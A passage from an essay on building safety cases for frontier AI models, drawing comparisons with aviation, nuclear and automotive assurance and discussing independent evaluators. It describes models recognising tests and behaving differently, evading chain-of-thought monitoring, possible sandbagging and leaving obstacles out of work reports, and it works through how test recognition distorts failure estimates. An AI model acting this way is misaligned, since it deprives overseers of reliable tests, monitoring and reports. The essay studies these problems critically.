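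The operational design domain is also missing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word requests. The overspeed program had even more possible inputs, but its testers knew that speeds well below 108 per cent should all be treated alike, so a few tests could represent many readings. Nobody has a comparable rule for requests in ordinary language, where changing one word can change what a model does.

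Developers can partly restore a defined domain of use by limiting where a model works and which tools it has. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case for frontier AI to "a given context". A safety case is much easier to make for a model that can only read files on one isolated computer than for the same model with access to a bank account. OpenAI's separate reviews for research, internal use and release follow this logic, although release covers almost anything the public might do with a model.

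OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Aviation limits failures in its worst severity category to about one in a billion flight hours, but AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent limit.

Even an agreed limit on failures would be hard to test. Suppose people give a model 100 million tasks a day, and its developer wants at most one seriously harmful action a year. The model could then fail only once in 36.5 billion tasks. By the 4.6/p rule used for Sizewell B, testers would need about 168 billion tasks without a failure, or 4.6 years of normal use. OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within a couple of months, so each model would be obsolete long before its test ended.

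The rule also assumes that testers choose tasks in the proportions that occur in service. Some users search for *jailbreaks*, requests that make a model ignore its restrictions, whereas the demands on a reactor's software don't depend on where its faults are. A request that random testing would never produce can become common the day after somebody posts it online.

Finally, a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the surrounding program, by retraining the model or altering its instructions. Shaw gives a cautionary example from ordinary software, a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The company had validated its last code release months earlier and regarded the new file as only data. A safety case for a model therefore has to state which changes would make its evidence out of date.

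### Tests that the model recognises

An engine behaves the same way on a test rig as it would under identical conditions in flight, but a language model may infer from an artificial-looking task that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*. It gives testers a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that a model is deceptive, because the model might recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway.

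The problem appears to be growing. Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report its test results and safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The two performed about equally on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to its developer's intentions.

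If a model recognises more of its tests, an unchanged score is weaker evidence than before. Mowshowitz concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground, but the results alone don't establish this because they don't show how much recognition changed the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it detects that it is being tested.

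| Tests recognised, out of 1,000 | Unrecognised tests | Failures expected | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 900 | 100 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 990 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02% |

In the last row, the testers have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failures. By the 4.6/p rule, they would then claim with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.46 per cent, when the true rate is more than four times that. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident without correcting the error.

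They could discard every test in which the model writes that it is being tested, but this would leave in the tests it recognises silently. Suppose that in the second row the model writes this in 300 tests and silently recognises the other 600. Discarding the 300 leaves 2 failures in 700 tests, an apparent rate of about 0.3 per cent. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already recognised some tests silently.

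OpenAI's training guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. This is sensible, but if a threshold is based on what the model writes, a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the model stops mentioning tests may end up with a model that still recognizes them.

A model that recognizes it is being tested may also score differently on tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests. This could mean that it is less capable or that it deliberately underperformed (*sandbagging*), and the score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI uses capability levels, such as "High" and "Critical", to decide how strong the safeguards must be, much as aviation uses assurance levels. An underestimate of a model's ability would therefore lead to weaker safeguards,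 just as Boeing's classification of MCAS did.

Records of real use are less exposed to this problem because the tasks are real. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and most external ones. But as with monitoring vehicles in service, the model is already doing real work when these records are collected.

A system card can report such results and leave readers to judge them. GPT-6.2 Astra's card disclosed that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A safety case would also have to argue that the model is still acceptable, specify for which uses, and state what would change that conclusion. Comparison with the previous model is a weak argument on its own, because several small declines in a row could each look tolerable but add up to a large one.

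### Who checks the developer?

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement made that month.

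Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

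| Assessor and developer | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may interview |
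| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; access to safety case documents; no publication of results on internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

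Apollo's assignment is the closest of these to a safety case. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first rests on design evidence, the second on tests and the third on monitoring. The second and third also depend on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them. GPT-6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade monitoring is therefore a problem for the last three claims.

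Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

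Limited access may be enough to check a specific claim, such as whether a set of tests is broad enough. It is much less suited to finding an assumption the developer never thought to question. Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots in internal coordination sheets, so an assessor who received only the main safety documents could easily have missed them. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures.

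Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recalls that outside researchers investigating an earlier incident at OpenAI had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months should allow more careful work.

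Unlike the regulator at Sizewell B, the new assessors cannot hold a system back, and the developers choose them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Developers could then no longer choose their assessors, but a government body would still need enough skilled people. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated approvals had 24 engineers.

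Common standards would help either kind of assessor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Disclosure is also voluntary for now. Under the rules OpenAI announced in September, researchers report misalignment incidents to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). By contrast, the UN regulation for automated vehicles requires critical events to be reported.

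### Is a graded argument good enough?

Shaw argues that generative AI can support only probabilistic assurances because it rests on statistics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, has a more basic objection. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* accepts that developers can list worrying scenarios and watch for early signs of each, but argues that the list will never be complete, because a system that surpasses people in new ways may do things nobody could have expected.

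Relying on probability isn't enough to disqualify a safety case, since the rules for jet engines also accept a small chance that a disk will burst. The engine figure is credible because it rests on a physical model, a record of how often parts fail, and some reason to think that the protections are independent. AI developers have much less to support an estimate for misaligned behaviour, so a claim of one in a billion would be false precision.

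Developers can still make a more modest argument. Shaw proposes *sufficient correctness*, in which the confidence required depends on the consequences of failure and on how likely a person is to notice a problem and step in. A model that drafts letters for someone to check needs less evidence than one that changes a hospital's software overnight. She also warns that people tend to give successful products new responsibilities, and that the required confidence should rise accordingly. A safety case based on this idea would specify the model's tools and permissions, how it is monitored, and which results would lead the developer to withdraw it.

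Monitoring answers MIRI's objection only where people can contain the harm. If a monitor detects that a model has deleted the wrong files, engineers can restore them from a backup and apply the lesson to the next version. Monitoring offers little protection against harm that is irreversible or spreads faster than people can respond. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. Nobody can yet make that estimate with much confidence, so developers have reason to keep a model's permissions narrow, and not to proceed with training or release when no monitor could stop the worst plausible outcome in time.
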